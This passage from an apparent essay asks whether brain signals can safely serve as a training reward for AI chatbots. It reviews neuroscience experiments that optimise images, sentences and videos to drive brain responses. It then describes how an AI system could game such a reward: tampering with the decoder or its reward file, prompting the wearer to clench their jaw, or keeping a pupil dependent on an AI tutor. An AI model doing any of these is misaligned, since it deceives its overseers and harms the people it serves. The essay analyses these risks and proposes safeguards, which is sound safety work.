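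Other researchers use the neuron itself to score the images. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the neuron's firing rate just afterwards became the image's score. Software used the scores to propose the next batch of images. A chatbot that learns from a reader's live brain signal follows the same loop, with the reader in place of the neuron. The image generator in a similar study, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, can produce pictures that resemble no particular object, so the picture that excites a neuron most may not show anything a person would recognise.

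*Human brain responses are modulated* extended this work to people. The researchers used an encoding model, based on eight people's fMRI recordings, to search 72,000 photographs for those predicted to most excite areas responding to faces, bodies or words. They also used it to generate synthetic images for the same purpose. Six new people then viewed the images in a scanner. The images chosen for maximum response evoked more activity in the target areas than those chosen for an average response. Synthetic images evoked more activity than the best photographs in one further face area and one further body area, but less in the main word area.

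The difference in response between the maximum and average images was larger for people whose responses the encoding model predicted more accurately. More accurate models of the brain may therefore be more effective tools for influencing it. A second session used synthetic images made for each person's own face area. That area responded slightly more to these images than to those made for the other participants, but the difference was not significant.

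In the experiment closest to chatbot training, *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They used GPT-2 XL's internal features to predict activity in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. The predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest, and tested these on new readers. The table shows the change in response compared with ordinary sentences.

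| Test | New readers | "Drive" sentences | "Suppress" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence types mixed together | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Sentences grouped by type | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Sentences edited by software instead of found by search | 2 | +57% | No suppression |

The size of the effect depended heavily on the design, and each test had few readers, but the direction was the same in both tests of the found sentences. The editing method failed to suppress activity, probably because it often produced text resembling a list of words, which the encoding model had not been trained on.

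The sentences that drove the language network most, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", are not good writing, while "We were sitting on the couch" was meant to suppress it. Activity was higher for sentences that were less predictable, less grammatical or less plausible, with correlations of about −0.3. A chatbot rewarded for this activity would tend to drift towards odd and broken sentences. Nobody has proposed the language network as a measure of approval, and these experiments did not target the brain's value regions. But those regions may also respond to surprise, and training on their activity could then push a chatbot in a similar direction.

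### Media shaped by models of the brain

Scanning viewers is too slow to guide an image or video generator through hundreds of attempts, so several recent projects use models that predict the brain's response. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) searched for two-second videos that would excite chosen parts of the visual cortex. Each prompt was a list of attributes, such as subject, lighting and camera movement. In each round, software scored 20 candidates by their predicted response, kept the best 30%, and combined and altered their prompts to make new ones. The search covered 400 still images, then 200 videos based on the best image.

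The videos optimised for a face area showed faces, and those optimised for an area linked to social perception showed interactions. In another test, Tang and colleagues started the search from a picture of two stacked plasticine discs. When they optimised the video for the social area, the discs developed face-like features and moved in a coordinated way, which raised the predicted signal without showing any people.

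The same encoding model guided the search and scored most of the results, so some of the high scores may reflect the model's errors, like the luck in the selection example. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used a better check, scoring images optimised for one encoding model with a second model that had played no part in the search. The second model also predicted rising responses, and for most people and regions it predicted higher responses to the new images than to the best natural ones. Chen and colleagues then made images to change activity in the amygdala, a deep structure that is not primarily sensory, and tested them on new participants in a scanner. The measured responses matched the predictions. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a similar method for generating images to target the amygdala and its parts.

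Encoding models now cover film and speech as well as pictures. TRIBE, which won a 2025 competition for predicting brain responses, predicts activity across the cortex from a video's pictures, sound and dialogue. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) uses its successor, TRIBE v2, to synthesise inputs that maximise the predicted activity of chosen regions.

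A video that is predicted to produce a strong brain response does not necessarily hold people's attention. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, used TRIBE to predict how strongly the cortex would respond to each second of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They compared these predictions with each video's graph of the moments viewers replay most. After they allowed for position in the video, the average correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). Loudness alone gave 0.04. A trained readout of the predicted activity appeared to reach 0.47, but it had learned a replay pattern that many videos share. With a stricter control, its predictions matched a video's own graph no better than another video's.

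This result is some reassurance that nobody can yet use such a model to make videos irresistible. It also counts against using predicted brain activity as a reward, because a generator could greatly raise the prediction without giving viewers anything they value. The test was limited because all the videos were already popular and TRIBE's output leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region that best forecast popularity in Genevsky and colleagues' work. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), which presents TRIBE v2, describes a more basic limit, which is that the model treats the brain as a passive observer. It therefore cannot represent a viewer who decides to stop watching.

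### Wireheading and three ways to raise the signal

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Doctors later described a few patients with implanted electrodes who stimulated themselves compulsively. The term "wireheading" comes from such electrodes, and in AI safety it means raising a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal is meant to indicate. Like the smoker's craving, these cases show that wanting something strongly does not prove it is valuable.

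An AI system rewarded according to a person's brain signal could raise the signal in three ways without being more useful. It could interfere with the sensor or decoder, produce outputs that trigger the reaction but lack the value that the reaction is meant to indicate, or change the person so that they react more easily.

A system needs some access to the equipment to interfere with it. An agent that can run code on the decoder's computer could change the file that records the rewards. A chatbot that can only write text has fewer options, but it could ask the wearer to clench their teeth, because EEG electrodes also pick up the electrical activity of the jaw muscles. The system wouldn't need to understand the equipment, because it could find such a trick by chance, like the trigger in the earlier example. The systems trained in the experiments described so far had no such access. Developers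 can reduce the risk by running the decoder on a separate machine, keeping the decoder fixed during training, and discarding recordings that contain muscle activity.

Those precautions don't help when an output triggers the reaction but lacks the value the reaction is meant to indicate, because the sensor works, the decoder reads the signal correctly, and the person really does react. The plasticine faces and the broken sentences are laboratory examples. In a chatbot, the equivalent might be praise, alarm or a surprising claim, depending on which reactions the decoder doesn't distinguish from approval.

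Changes to the person are harder to recognise, because the signal may still measure what it did before. Suppose an AI maths tutor earns reward from a pupil's relief at getting an answer. If the pupil learns the subject, each answer brings less relief, and the reward falls steadily from 1 to 0.3 over 100 lessons, for a total of about 65. If the pupil stays dependent on the tutor, the reward stays at 1 and the total is 100. Training the tutor to maximise the total therefore rewards keeping the pupil dependent, even though the relief is real every time. The machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's example also gains reward by changing the person, in its case by manipulating someone into wanting something easy to provide.

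Developers can remove much of this incentive by rewarding each answer separately, so that training never credits an answer for its effect on later reactions. The pupil might still become dependent as a side effect, but training would not favour answers for causing it.

Each failure needs a different check, and a check that detects one can miss another.

| Failure | A check that could reveal it | A check that would miss it |
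|---|---|---|
| Interference with the sensor or decoder | A second sensor of a different type | The decoder's own confidence |
| Outputs that set off the reaction without the value | The person's considered judgement a week later | A second sensor that responds to the same reaction |
| Changes to the person | Goals the person wrote down before using the system | The changed person's own approval |

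### Why a rating offers more protection

Systems can exploit ratings too, as Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest, since their reward models stood in for models trained on explicit choices. But a person giving a rating has a chance to notice the problem. If developers discover that a chatbot has begun to flatter people, they can tell raters the same day to mark flattery down. They can't use an instruction to switch off a flash of pleasure, so they would have to find out what the decoder is responding to, collect new recordings and recalibrate it. Even then, flattery might produce the same brain activity as honest praise for good work.

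A rater who dislikes both answers, suspects manipulation or finds the question improper can also refuse and say why, and developers learn something from the refusal. A person wearing a headset can take it off, but can't easily withhold a single reaction while it is on. Even a decoder that detects unease would not show whether the person objects to the answer, the topic or being recorded.

Reflection only protects against this if raters take the time to reflect. A rater who spends three seconds on each pair gives something close to a first reaction. Reflection can also fail when the system is better at arguing than the reader. Suppose a chatbot talks someone into a poor investment with an argument they cannot fault. They might rate the answer highly after thinking it over, yet still feel an unease they can't justify. A brain signal that detects this unease could then be a better warning than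 the rating. But the same unease might accompany an accurate, unwelcome diagnosis, so it is a reason to check the answer more closely, not a reliable reason to penalise it.

### Signals kept out of training

Defenders of brain signals can reply that a system learns to exploit only the signals that affect its training. Developers could train on ratings and use brain recordings only to audit the result. If people's ratings improve but their brain responses don't, the model may have learned to exploit the raters. Auditing is a better use of a weak signal than making it the reward, because the signal's errors don't affect the model's training.

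An audit still needs a lot of data. Suppose the new version of a model is worse than the old one by 0.2 standard deviations of true value. A signal that has a correlation of 0.6 with true value would drop by only 0.12 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level, developers would need about 1,100 independent readings for each version. With a correlation of 0.19, they would need about 11,000.

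An audit also turns into optimisation if developers repeat it until a model passes. If a bad model passes 5% of the time by luck and they test 20 slightly different bad models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. They have then selected a model that passes because of the audit's errors, even though they never trained on the brain signal. To prevent this, they could set a limit on attempts in advance or collect recordings from new people for the final test.

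The audit helps most if its errors differ from those in the ratings. A reader who enjoys flattery may give a higher rating, smile and show more activity in the brain's value regions, so all three measures would favour the flattering answer. A brain signal is more likely to reveal problems the rater didn't report, such as confusion or fatigue.

### What safeguards can achieve

The simplest safeguard is to optimise less. In the table of chosen answers, picking the best of 10 gains almost half as much as picking the best of 1,000 when errors are random, and loses almost nothing when a trigger exists. But it is hard to know when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence penalty in the usual training objective acted like early stopping. It did not increase the gold reward reached at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this result could depend on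 their settings.

Aouad and colleagues' rule suggests limiting the KL divergence to about $\log M$ for $M$ comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons the limit is 6.9, which corresponds to picking the best of about 2,700 answers. In the trigger example, the gain had nearly disappeared when picking the best of 1,000 answers. The rule assumes that labels err at random, so with a brain signal it is better to treat the limit as a maximum and stop well short of it.

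Developers can also hold back one signal to check another, for example by selecting answers by EEG and checking them with skin responses. If each signal has a correlation of 0.6 with true value and their errors are independent, the two signals have a correlation of 0.36 with each other. The strongest EEG signal out of 1,000 answers should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the skin response to that answer should be only about 1.2 above. A weaker skin response is therefore expected. But if the mean skin response to 20 such answers is close to the average for all answers, the shortfall is too large to be explained by chance, and the selected answers probably scored high because of an error in the EEG decoder.

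Neither method shows whether people would endorse the result. To find out, developers need to compare versions by considered judgement, such as the choice people make a week after trying the advice. About 300 such comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference if 58% of people favour one version. If the new version does better on the brain signal but not in the considered choices, training should stop until someone finds out why. Considered judgements are also a proxy, and a system trained on them for long enough would learn to exploit their errors too. Because they are slow to collect, developers can gather only enough for occasional checks, which reduces this risk.

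Judging answers one at a time can still miss a gradual change in the person. The pupil with the maths tutor might approve of every answer and still regret the year of tutoring. The person therefore has to approve of the whole process, including what the sensor records, how the system uses it and how the system may change them. Before starting, the pupil could write down what they want, such as being able to solve equations alone, and later test themselves without the tutor. Developers could also assign some users at random to a version trained without brain signals and compare how both groups do after three months.

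Approval in advance is also flawed, because nobody can foresee every change and people sometimes change for good reasons. A pupil who set out to learn algebra may decide after a month to study history instead and leave the equations to the tutor. The tutor may have encouraged this because it raised the signal, or the pupil may have found a better interest. A friend or teacher who knew the pupil beforehand could help to work out which happened, but would be relying on their own judgement of what is good for the pupil.
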